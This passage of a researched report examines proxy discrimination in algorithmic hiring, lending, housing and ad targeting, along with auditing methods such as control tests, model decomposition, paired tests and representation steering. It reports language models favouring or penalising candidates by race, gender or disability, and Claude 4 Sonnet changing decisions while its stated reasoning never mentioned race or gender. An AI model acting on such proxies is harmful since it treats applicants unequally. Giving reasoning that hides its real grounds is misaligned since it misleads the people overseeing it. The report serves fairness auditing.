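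They therefore separately examined each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. At 10.6 percent of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. Asian applicants faced such a gap at 5.3 percent of positions. If the models at the affected positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

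How someone plays a game reveals much less about race than a name or an address does, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Race could still have influenced its models through the choice of training examples. If an employer's staff were mostly white, and people from different backgrounds played somewhat differently, a model that rewarded resemblance to the staff would have favoured white applicants. This explanation is a guess, because Bommasani and colleagues measured how the models treated each group but didn't trace the gaps to particular features of the games. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so an employer might have had a justification that doesn't appear in the data.

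Applicants find such gaps harder to escape when employers share a supplier. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for any other job they applied for within 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if the models had judged them independently. If some feature of the games did stand in for race, it would have affected an applicant's chances with each employer for which the results were reused.

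Some rejected applicants and their advocates name the proxies they suspect. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* cites a 2025 complaint that accuses the broadcaster Sirius XM of screening out Black applicants with software that used their schools, past employers and zip codes. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the Federal Trade Commission that personality tests sold by the consulting firm Aon measured characteristics that are "close proxies" for autism and mental illness, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. These are allegations, like Derek Mobley's against Workday, and plaintiffs usually have to make them before they have seen how the software works.

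### Lenders that counted an applicant's college

State investigators can demand a company's records without going to trial. Massachusetts did so with Earnest, a student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest scored applicants for student loan refinancing. Until September 2017, one input was the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, a government figure for how often borrowers from that college default.

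The default rate works much like a postcode, because everyone from the same college received the same subscore for it, however reliably they had paid their own debts. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points, and that this affected both approvals and loan terms. It did not publish the size of the gap. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in any future model.

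*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the settlement as a case about artificial intelligence, but the scoring model that used the default rate was a scorecard. Earnest's staff chose its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, so there is no doubt that the model used the rate. Finding out whether the rate was useful because of race would require comparing borrowers of different races from the same college. Massachusetts did not need to do this because it was alleging disparate impact. It based the claim partly on the federal credit act, which the CFPB no longer reads as covering disparate impact.

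An applicant would have struggled to discover any of this. When Earnest's employees turned someone down by hand, they picked the reasons for the refusal letter from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational variables, and employees who could not find the real reason chose another. The state alleged that some applicants therefore received the wrong explanation. The woman whose lender used her postcode is entitled to a similar letter, but she could not tell whether it was accurate.

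Upstart, a lending platform that uses AI, faced a similar complaint. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared two hypothetical borrowers and said that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart then stopped considering the average admission test scores at an applicant's college and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted its inputs to treat colleges that serve minorities the same as others, and appointed a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, to monitor the model.

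The monitor concluded that Upstart's model used no proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Graduates' average income probably correlates with race too, so the monitor presumably required more than correlation to call a variable a proxy. The monitor also found less discriminatory alternatives, but Upstart refused to adopt them because they predicted repayment less accurately. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was too small to matter in practice. The two sides had agreed on how to test for disparities but disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce them.

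### How much does a model gain by inferring race?

Earnest's critics could point to a single input, but in a learned model, information about race may be spread across all the inputs. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) therefore asked how much inferring race contributes to a model's predictions in total. They predicted defaults on American mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models, and considered two reasons why the machine-learning models might do better. A flexible model can find relationships that a simpler one misses, for example that extra income greatly affects a poor borrower's risk of default but barely affects a rich one's. It can also "triangulate", or infer an excluded trait such as race from the permitted features.

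One way to separate the two is to give race to the old model and see how much it improves. If machine learning did better mainly by inferring race, simply telling the old model each borrower's race should produce much of the same gain. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Take some invented figures:

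| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| New | 0.865 | 0.866 |

The total improvement from the old model without race to the new model with it is 0.016. Race accounts for 0.002 of this, or 12.5 percent, if it is added to the old model, but only 0.001, or about 6 percent, if the lender switches to the new model first, because the new model already captures part of the information that race would add. The researchers acknowledge in a summary for VoxEU that the order matters, but say that it does not change their conclusion. In the real mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues attributed 8 percent or less of the gain in accuracy to triangulation.

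Black and Hispanic borrowers were still less likely than others to benefit from the new technology. When the researchers simulated how lenders would use the predictions, the inequality appeared in the interest rates of people who got a mortgage, while disadvantaged groups became more likely to get a loan. Since triangulation added so little accuracy, most of the unequal effect probably came from the more flexible use of features such as income.

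That inference may not hold, because a small share of the accuracy need not mean a small share of the inequality. Most mortgage borrowers are white, so even a large change in Black borrowers' scores would hardly affect an average over all borrowers. The result also comes from ordinary mortgage data, and a lender with hundreds of facts about people's shopping could infer race better than these models did.

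A more recent study found larger gaps but did not look for their source. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained several models without sensitive attributes on 20,000 applications to a southern European online lender, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Alcarva compared approval rates for a disadvantaged group, defined by a mixture of ethnicity and social position, with those for other applicants.

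| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

With logistic regression, the lender would approve the disadvantaged group at about two thirds of the rate for everyone else. The neural network, a more complex model, was more accurate, and its results were more unequal. This could be because it was better at inferring group membership or because it was better at finding real differences in risk, and the comparison doesn't show which. The group was defined partly by poverty, which may affect repayment directly.

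Logistic regression also approved reliable payers from the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often than reliable payers from elsewhere. This gap does not prove that the model misjudged them, because accurate scores can produce the same kind of gap. In the second version of the earlier lending example, location matters in itself and every score is right. The lender still refuses about 80 percent of the people in group 1 who would have repaid, compared with about 20 percent of those in group 0, because more of group 1 live in the riskier area.

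Alcarva narrowed the gap considerably with a modest loss of accuracy. One method, reweighing, gives some past loans more weight than others in training, so that group membership and repayment are no longer correlated in the weighted data. This raised the ratio of approval rates to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and trains the first model to make that prediction fail. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, which is still higher than that of the untreated logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

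The small drop in AUC suggests that much of the gap was avoidable, but AUC is an average over all applicants, so it would hide a larger loss of accuracy within a small group. The small drop also does not show that a proxy caused the gap, because both methods push groups' results closer together whether the difference came from inferring applicants' group membership or from features that affect repayment.

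### Facebook's audiences

Advertisers can give Facebook a list of people, such as their existing customers, and ask it to show an advertisement to similar users. In 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups, who argued that tools like this let advertisers hide housing, job and credit offers from protected groups. It agreed to build a version for those advertisements, called Special Ad audiences, that would not use attributes such as gender and age.

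In the 2019 audit mentioned earlier, Piotr Sapiezynski and co-workers found the new version almost as skewed by gender and age as the original. They made lists of people with a known skew, such as mostly women, gave the same lists to both tools, and compared the audiences the tools produced. The new tool also reproduced skews by race and political leaning.

The audit is unusually good evidence because the researchers chose the lists themselves. They selected people by gender, not by hobbies or shopping habits, so whatever distinguished the women on one list from the men on another was due to gender. If the tool found more women without being given anyone's gender, the features it used must have been useful because they indicated gender. Those features therefore meet even the demanding definition, under which a proxy must get its usefulness from the protected attribute. Nobody outside the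 company knows which features these were, and the information about gender may have been spread over thousands of them.

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused it of breaking the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the act, and agreed to stop using Special Ad audiences for housing. It also promised to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people an advertiser made eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it. The department thus dealt with the proxies by controlling the results, without anyone having to identify them. Meta accepted court oversight until June 2026 and did not admit wrongdoing.

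### A tenant's missing voucher

Mary Louis, a Black woman, had paid her rent on time for 16 years when a landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions. She had a housing voucher, through which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, about 73 percent on average. According to her lawsuit, SafeRent's model ignored the vouchers and relied heavily on credit history, so it scored voucher holders as if they had to pay the whole rent themselves. Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented among voucher holders and have lower credit scores on average.

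Louis's main complaint was that the model lacked data on the tenants' vouchers, whereas most of the proxies described so far are features that a model should perhaps not have had. With that data, the model could have given less weight to a low income or a poor credit record for these tenants, much as adding savings data removed the influence of location in the earlier lending example. Because her lawyers were claiming disparate impact, they did not have to show that credit scores stood in for race.

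SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and that landlords made the decisions, but a federal judge let the case go ahead. The company settled in 2024 for almost $2.3 million without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the scores were discriminatory. It also agreed to have outside experts, approved by the plaintiffs, validate its future scoring systems, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

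In another voucher case, from 2023, it was clear what the software did. Harbor Group, a large landlord, used a chatbot that had been configured to turn away anyone with a voucher. The Fair Housing Act does not prohibit discrimination based on source of income, so the plaintiffs again had to argue that the rule disproportionately affected Black renters. Harbor Group agreed in a settlement to stop turning voucher holders away.

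### Which cases establish a proxy?

The table sorts the main cases by what the evidence supports. "Use" means that somebody has shown that the stand-in changed the system's output.

| Case | Stand-in for the protected attribute | Was use shown? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's résumé tool | "Women's", two women's colleges | Yes, according to insiders | Proxy for sex |
| Language models | Dialect | Yes, by experiment | Proxy for race, mixed with prestige |
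| Facebook's Special Ad audiences | Unknown combination of user data | Yes, by experiment | Proxy for gender and age |
| Mortgage models (Fuster and colleagues) | Combination of loan data | Yes, but with little effect on accuracy | Weak proxy for race |
| Earnest | College's default rate | Yes, but not why it was useful | Depends on the definition |
| Upstart | None, according to the monitor | No | Unequal results only |
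| pymetrics | None identified | No | Unequal results only |
| Southern European lender (Alcarva) | None identified | No | Unequal results only |
| SafeRent | Credit history, alleged | Alleged | Unequal results alleged |

Earnest is the hardest case to classify. If correlation with race is enough to make a variable a proxy, the college default rate was one, provided the state was right about who lost points. Johnson might also call it a proxy if past discrimination explains why some colleges' graduates have more trouble repaying. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the answer depends on the comparison within colleges, which nobody has published.

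The conclusions also reflect what each investigator could examine or test. Amazon's engineers could inspect their own tool, and the people who tested the language models and Facebook's audiences could choose the inputs. Bommasani and colleagues had far more data on real decisions, but they couldn't vary the inputs because the applicants had already played the games. Pymetrics may have used proxies as much as Amazon did. Finding out would require examining its models and having records of each applicant's race, which 60 percent of the applicants never gave.

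## Tests for proxies in a learned model, and where they fail

Suppose the lender that refused the Black applicant gives an auditor its model and its old loan records, which include each borrower's race. (Lenders seldom have that information, and estimating it introduces errors.) The auditor wants to know whether the postcode, or anything else in the model, is a proxy for race. Some tests measure capacity, or how well the features predict race, and others measure use, or how much the features change the score. An auditor who runs only one kind of test can seriously misjudge the model.

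### Predicting race from the features

The easiest test uses only the data, not the lender's model. The auditor measures how well each feature predicts the protected attribute A, for example with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Weerts and colleagues try this on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The feature most strongly associated with sex is the person's relationship to the householder, which scores only 0.271. But of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", all but one are men, and of the 2,331 recorded as "wife", all but three are women. The score is low because the other categories, such as "not in family", include many men and many women.

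An average like this can therefore hide values that reveal A almost perfectly. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, by an employee of the lending platform Upstart, proposes judging a feature by its most revealing values instead. The auditor sorts people by the feature, divides them into bins and finds the bin with the largest share of the protected group. If that share exceeds a threshold, the feature counts as a proxy. With one person per bin, some bin will always belong entirely to the protected group, so every feature counts as a proxy. Very large bins hide the small concentrations of protected-group members that the test is meant to find.

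A fixed threshold would also miss most features that reveal membership of a small minority. Suppose the auditor flags any feature with a bin in which 95 percent of people belong to the protected group. A group that makes up half of all applicants reaches that level if its members are 19 times as likely as other people to fall into the bin. For a group that makes up 3 percent of applicants, they would have to be 614 times as likely. The paper instead fixes this likelihood ratio and lets the threshold vary. With a ratio of 19, the smaller group's threshold falls to 37 percent.

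Someone still has to choose the ratio. The paper suggests comparing new features with ones that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which clearly differ between groups. That makes current practice the standard, which will not satisfy people who object to current practice. According to the paper, lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and complain that regulators have given them no concrete measure to apply.

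To catch combinations of features that act as a proxy, the auditor can train a second model to predict A from all the features. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the lender's. For instance, if A depends on the product of two features, a model that only adds features up will struggle to find that connection, but a more flexible model might rely on it heavily.

As with any measure of correlation, the result depends on the population and on which features the auditor combines. Tschantz points out that the language someone speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are an immigrant once we know which country they live in.

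Searching widely also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 features unrelated to A at the usual 5 percent significance level, about five will seem to be associated with it. Testing every pair as well would add about 250 more. Stricter standards can control this, but many real features are weakly associated with race, and with enough data even a strict test will flag most of them.

Even a perfect search would measure only how accurately a candidate proxy can identify a person's group. In the lending example, location correctly identifies the group of 80 percent of borrowers in both versions, but it predicts default because of group in one version and independently of group in the other.

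### The control test

In the control test, the auditor trains the model twice, once without A and once with it, and compares the weight of the suspected proxy. If the feature loses weight when A is included, it was partly substituting for A in the first model. The test roughly checks whether the feature meets the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with a group.

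In both versions of the lending example, the blind model's scores are three points worse for northerners than for southerners. When the auditor adds group membership to the model, the effect of location falls to zero in version one and stays at three points in version two, so the test distinguishes two cases that looked identical from outside. The result can also fall in between. In the insurer's model, half of the feature's weight of 2 came from guessing group membership, so adding group membership would reduce the weight to 1.

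The table adds three cases in which the answer is less helpful or needs more interpretation.

| What the records contain | Effect of location without A | Effect of location with A |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults that depend only on group (version one) | 3 points | 0 |
| Defaults that depend only on location (version two) | 3 points | 3 points |
| Defaults that depend on location in opposite ways for the two groups | 3 points | 0 |
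| Ratings by managers who mark down group 1 | 6 points | 0 |
| Ratings by managers who mark down the north | 6 points | 6 points |

In the third case, features interact. Suppose that in group 1, 11 percent of northerners and 8 percent of southerners default, while in group 0, 3 percent of northerners and 6 percent of southerners do. Northerners' risk is then three points higher than southerners' in group 1 and three points lower in group 0. If the auditor adds group as a single extra term, these differences cancel out and the test gives zero, as in version one. He might wrongly conclude that location doesn't help predict risk once he knows a borrower's group. Estimating the effect of location separately for each group would reveal the differences. In a model that combines dozens of features, however, nobody can check every combination, and there may be no single weight to compare.

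The last two rows concern unfair outcomes. In the earlier hiring example, managers underrated group 1, and location mattered to the model only because it indicated group. The control test detects this. Now suppose the managers ignore each person's group but distrust everyone from the north because most people there belong to group 1. They rate 32 percent of northerners and 38 percent of southerners as strong, whatever their group. The blind model learns the same six-point difference as before, but adding A leaves it unchanged, so the control test does not detect the proxy.

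An auditor would then conclude that location is not a proxy, even though the managers used it as a stand-in for group. The same would happen with a model trained on the decisions of a clerk who practised redlining. The control test is good at finding a proxy that the model constructed, but it can miss one that people already built into Y.

The test also depends on people who live where most of their group does not. In the lending example, 1,000 members of group 1 live in the south. If segregation were more severe and only 1 percent of the group lived there, the auditor would have 50 such borrowers. He would expect five of them to default in version one and three in version two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test therefore has the least data where segregation is most severe, which is also where people worry most about postcodes.

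### Taking the model apart

A proxy may also be a calculation somewhere inside the model that matches no single feature. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for these by breaking a model into parts and measuring both capacity and use for each one. A part, P, counts as a proxy if its association with A is above one threshold and its influence on the decision is above another. They define association as

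1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

where H stands for uncertainty, so H(P | A) is how unsure we remain about P after learning A. The formula gives 1 when P and A determine each other and 0 when they are unrelated. To measure influence, the auditor takes one person's case, replaces the result of P with its result for someone else chosen at random, and checks whether the decision changes. The influence of P is how often this happens.

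A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to break up in this way. The algorithm calculates the two numbers for every question and every branch, then lists the parts that pass both thresholds. Datta and colleagues prove that it finds every such part.

Searching for proxies inside a model can expose one that a comparison of outcomes would miss. For example, a retailer guesses from purchases which customers are pregnant and advertises baby products to them. To hide this, it also advertises the products to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. Pregnancy no longer predicts who is sent the advertisements, but the guess is still in the model and still affects the result.

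Datta and colleagues used the same census data as Weerts and colleagues to train a model that predicted who had a high income. They withheld marital status and then used an algorithm to search the model for proxies for it. The search showed that the model relied on the person's relationship to the householder, which is nearly the same information. When the researchers removed that feature and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and investment losses into a new proxy. An auditor checking features one at a time would probably not have thought to combine those three.

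People have to judge which of the proxies found by the algorithm are acceptable. In a model that predicted school grades, the algorithm found that little time spent studying was a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers thought this use was fine, since study time has an obvious bearing on grades. They were more concerned about a model of who uses contraception in Indonesia, in which a low level of education was a proxy for religion.

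The verdict also depends on how someone wrote the program. Datta and colleagues list four conditions that a definition of proxy use should satisfy:

- Using A directly counts as proxy use.
- Replacing A with a perfect predictor of A makes no difference.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to A has no proxy use.

They prove that no definition can satisfy all four if it considers only which outputs follow from which inputs, because a proxy inside a model can cancel out before it reaches the output. They therefore examine the written steps of the calculation. Two models can then make the same decision about every applicant even if only one contains a proxy. Someone interested in how the lender reasons may accept this, but an applicant who cares about the result may find it odd.

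The method requires data on A and access to the model's code. Datta and colleagues also acknowledge that it can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong influence, as in the earlier example of the hundred weak traits.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve much of that problem for models that add up weighted features:

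score = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

They let a part of the model include any fraction of each term, so that

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Association is now the square of the correlation between P and A, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the score. A computer can search all possible fractions at once for the most influential part whose association is above a given level. This exact search sometimes fails to finish. A faster, approximate search never misses a proxy but sometimes reports a possible one where none exists.

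Each of the hundred weak traits alone has an association with group of 0.04, below the 0.05 that Yeom and colleagues suggest as roughly the highest sensible threshold. But under this definition, the total number of traits a person has is also part of the model, and its association with group is 0.81.

Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities. They removed every variable that directly measured race and trained a model on the remaining 90. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up, but a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85 and substantially influenced the predictions.

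Their method also allows a version of business necessity. The auditor can exempt one feature that has a good justification, such as previous convictions in a model that predicts crime. A proxy is then excused if it stops being a proxy when the auditor removes the exempt feature, and if it is not much more closely associated with A than the exempt feature is alone. Without the second condition, a lender could combine an exempt feature with a harmless-looking one to reveal race far more accurately than the exempt feature does.

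They applied this to a list that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They could not examine the police model, so they trained their own to imitate it, and it explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. Their model contained only weak proxies for race, and much of what they found came from one feature, gang membership. When they exempted gang membership, no remaining part of the model had an association with race above 0.033.

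That is reassuring only if the exemption is justified. Gang membership plausibly causes people to get involved in shootings. But if the police were quicker to record Black men as gang members, exempting the feature would leave out of the test the part of the model that most needed checking.

### Changing part of an application

An auditor who cannot inspect a model's internals can still send it applications. In a paired test, two applications differ only in a signal of A, such as a name or a pronoun, so any difference in the results must come from that signal and is direct evidence that the model uses it. The auditor needs no records of anyone's race, because he chose the signal.

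Paired tests suit language models that read whole résumés. They are nearly useless for a blind credit model that never receives the applicant's name, because changing the name cannot change the score. The model would pass perfectly even if its other features strongly predicted race.

The auditor could change the postcode instead. In both versions of the lending example, moving an applicant from the south to the north raises the score from 0.06 to 0.09. This proves that the model uses location, but it doesn't prove that location stands in for group, because the result is the same in both versions.

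An auditor could instead change everything that would have been different if the applicant had been white, but he would have to decide how. Her address, school, savings, job history and way of writing might all have been different. If he leaves her savings alone, he assumes that race had no effect on them. If he increases them, the application describes a richer person, and the model may be right to predict a lower risk of default.

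Weerts and colleagues report a dispute about whether such comparisons make sense. Critics argue that race is a social position, so it can't be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Defenders reply that attempting the comparison at least forces auditors to specify which causes of unfavourable treatment they mean. In practice, how hard the comparison is to make depends on the signal. An auditor can easily delete the word "women's" from a résumé, but it is hard to rewrite the whole résumé as a man would have written it. To test whether a model that analyses photographs reacts to skin colour, an auditor would need pictures of people who differ only in skin colour.

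Paired tests can also mislead because the test is simpler than the task the model does in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés with different names, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. With a short, generic description of the task, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates were close to zero. When they added a real company's name, location and culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by between 6 and 9 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all settings, differences in interview rates reached 12 points, and wherever there was a bias, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

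The bias depended on the prompt in ways that would have been hard to predict. It disappeared when the researchers asked the leading models to reason before answering, then returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference. An employer that tested its system with one prompt and then used another could therefore be quite wrong about whether its hiring was biased.

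The models' written reasoning did not help either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, but its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

### Feature-importance scores

Lenders often use software that ranks features by how much they contribute to a model's scores. These rankings are supposed to measure how much the model uses each feature, but they become arbitrary when features contain overlapping information.

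Suppose a model gives postcode a weight of 1, and the lender then adds the district name, which carries exactly the same information. Any two weights that add up to 1 now produce the same scores, so the split depends on the training method, not the data. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 if one feature gets all the weight, so it gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 1 for every split without a negative weight. As Tschantz notes, its results are then highly unstable, and either feature may end up with a weight of zero.

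With ten overlapping features, ridge regression would give each a weight of 0.1. Location might then appear near the bottom of the ranking, although the scores depend on it as much as before. An auditor can add up the ten weights only if he already knows that the features belong together, which is much less obvious for shopping habits than for postcodes and district names.

This is also a problem for the control test. If postcode and race carried the same information, adding race under ridge regression would reduce the weight on postcode from 1 to 0.5, so postcode would look like a proxy for race. If the auditor started with race and added postcode, race would look like a proxy for postcode. Tschantz concludes that choosing between these answers takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

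An auditor can also measure a feature's importance by removing it and seeing what changes. The results may differ depending on whether the auditor leaves the feature blank, replaces everyone's value with the average or retrains the model without it. For image models, saliency maps highlight the pixels that affect a prediction most. Weerts and colleagues point out that a map highlighting someone's face does not show whether the model is responding to skin colour or to something else about the face. Even a correct explanation of a model can mislead an auditor about why it treats people as it does.

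### Looking inside a neural network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation, which each layer transforms in turn. To look for race in this representation, an auditor can give the model many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, record the numbers, and subtract the average for white names from the average for Black names. The result is a direction in the model's internal space along which the two groups differ on average.

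Finding such a direction shows that the model can distinguish the groups, but not that it uses the distinction in its decisions. This is about as surprising as a loan officer knowing which names are more common among Black Americans. To test whether the model uses the distinction, the auditor has to change the representation and see whether the decision changes.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested both the outputs and the internals of Gemma-3, an open model from Google. They gave it 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with the same credit scores, incomes and loan details but different names. Its approval rates and confidence in its decisions were the same for Black and white names. But the average difference between its internal representations of the two kinds of application grew steadily across the layers, from zero to about 1,200 on the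 model's own scale.

They then added multiples of this difference to the representations of individual applications. At sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Pushing applications with white names towards the average for Black names could change many decisions, but the opposite push changed far fewer. In another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite push had the larger effect.

To produce these reversals, the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, which made the signal much stronger than any name produces. At the difference's natural size, the decisions showed no gap, so the experiment does not show that the model was using race when it judged the original applications. It is good evidence that the model carries information that can change a decision, and that a clean result from a paired test may not last if someone alters the model or its instructions.

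Removing a signal from a model is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding a large amount of it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives a clear example, though not one about hiring. A model classified pictures of people in various occupations, whose gender was ambiguous, as male or female. It labeled 65 percent of the nurses female. Removing the gender direction from one of the model's middle layers lowered this to 30 percent, and lowered the figure for preschool teachers from 60 to 40 percent. There were only 20 pictures for each occupation, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the model was clearly using the gender information.

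Karvonen and Marks applied a gentler version of this to hiring. They found the race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, then adjusted the representation of each résumé as the model read it. For a single direction, the formula is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the representation, u is the direction for race, v · u is how far the résumé lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the averages for the two groups. The adjustment moves every résumé to the midpoint and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged. In four open models, it cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and typically to below 1 point.

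In their most useful test for proxies, the researchers took the names off the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the graduates of the Black universities. Race could explain this, but so could something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. Adjusting the direction for race, which the researchers had derived without using any colleges, removed most of the gap. The adjustment should have made little difference if the models had been responding only to prestige.

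This test comes closer than any of the others to showing that a model uses a feature because of what it reveals about A, but it isn't proof. A direction that separates Black names from white ones may also carry information about class or region, and the adjustment would remove that too. If the adjustment doesn't change the decision, the model may still use race, since the information could exist in a form that no single direction captures. Tripathy and Buckmann tried but failed to trace the racial difference in Gemma-3 to specific, interpretable features.

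Sometimes the suspected proxy is a model's judgement about the person. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured several open models' internal estimates of a user's competence. Gender, race and social class all affected these estimates, even where the models' answers showed no gap between groups. Altering the estimates directly changed how the models behaved in a hiring task. The estimates resemble the parts of a decision tree that Datta and colleagues look for, since both are associated with A and can influence the outcome.

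The method can also help to find the source of a bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour Black and female candidates and penalise disabled ones. It traces part of this to alignment training, the stage at which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. That training shifted the models' representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds. A company that checked only race and gender might think its training had overcorrected slightly, and miss the penalty for disabled applicants.

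All these experiments require access to a model's internal numbers. Outsiders have this access for open models, but not for the commercial models that many employers rent.

### Are people easier to audit?

Although tests for proxies can fail in many ways, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a model is easier to hold to account than a loan officer, contrary to what some lawyers believe. They call human thought "the original black box". Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with a different name on the résumé, and the same manager may judge the same résumé differently at different times of day.

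Kim and Eisler argue that a model has three advantages as a source of evidence. It applies the same criteria to everyone, so a disparity is less likely to be noise. An auditor can rerun it with altered inputs, or compare it with an alternative model and measure the difference. It is also a single process, whereas a manager's decision mixes official criteria with mood, habit, office culture and prejudice. Even language models, whose answers vary, produce stable patterns over many cases. Kim and Eisler cite research in which such models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent disparities by race and gender.

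These advantages matter in court. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart, partly because thousands of managers using their own discretion did not amount to a common practice. In 2025 a judge described Workday's screening system as a "unified policy" when she let other applicants join Derek Mobley's age claim. A company also has to defend a model more precisely than a manager's general impression, which may be difficult if its own engineers cannot explain how the model works.

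Kim and Eisler set out to discuss only unequal results, and on those they are persuasive. An auditor with the model and a set of applicants can measure a disparity without understanding the model's internals. Their claim about consistency needs some care, because Karvonen and Marks found that a company description or a stricter instruction could create a racial gap where there had been none. The auditor therefore has to test the prompt the employer uses. The claim that a model is one simple process is also more convincing for measuring a disparity than for explaining it, because overlapping features make explanation difficult.

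Kim and Eisler think few legal cases against algorithms have succeeded because people lack information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm judged them, and those who suspect it see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose letting civil rights groups sue after testing systems with invented applicants, as they already can in housing. They also want companies that use algorithms to report their results by protected group, and regulators to have a right to those totals without needing the source code.

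The woman who was refused a loan could learn from reports like these whether her lender turns down Black applicants more often than others, but not whether the postcode stood in for race. Totals are not enough to distinguish the two versions of the lending example, and tests with invented applicants have the same limits as any other paired test.

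## Using protected data to find and correct proxies

An auditor needs records of applicants' race to run a control test or count refusals by race. Without them, a lender cannot tell whether its model is using postcodes and purchases as proxies for race. But keeping those records makes refused applicants suspicious of the lender's decisions.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think designers should record protected attributes for testing but keep them out of decisions. They worry that a company's model might pass testing while an employee looks up each applicant's race and combines it with the model's recommendation, so they want regulation to allow the records to be used only for checking the system. The tear-off sheet in hiring follows the same principle, but somebody must keep a record of which sheet belongs to which application so that an auditor can match them later.

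A legal duty to keep the records would also make them less suspicious, because all lenders would hold them, just as they hold postcodes. Not having the records may also put a lender at risk. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that courts can already draw inferences against a party to a lawsuit that fails to produce information it could have provided.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Applicants may not want a lender to know their race, religion or health, whatever it promises to do with the information. Records can leak, and future managers or governments may find other uses for them. A company can reduce these risks by having someone else hold the answers. After its 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, Meta began inviting users to state their race in a survey run by the polling firm YouGov (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness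 Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, 2024). The survey relies on secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without sharing their records with each other. But people can decline to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

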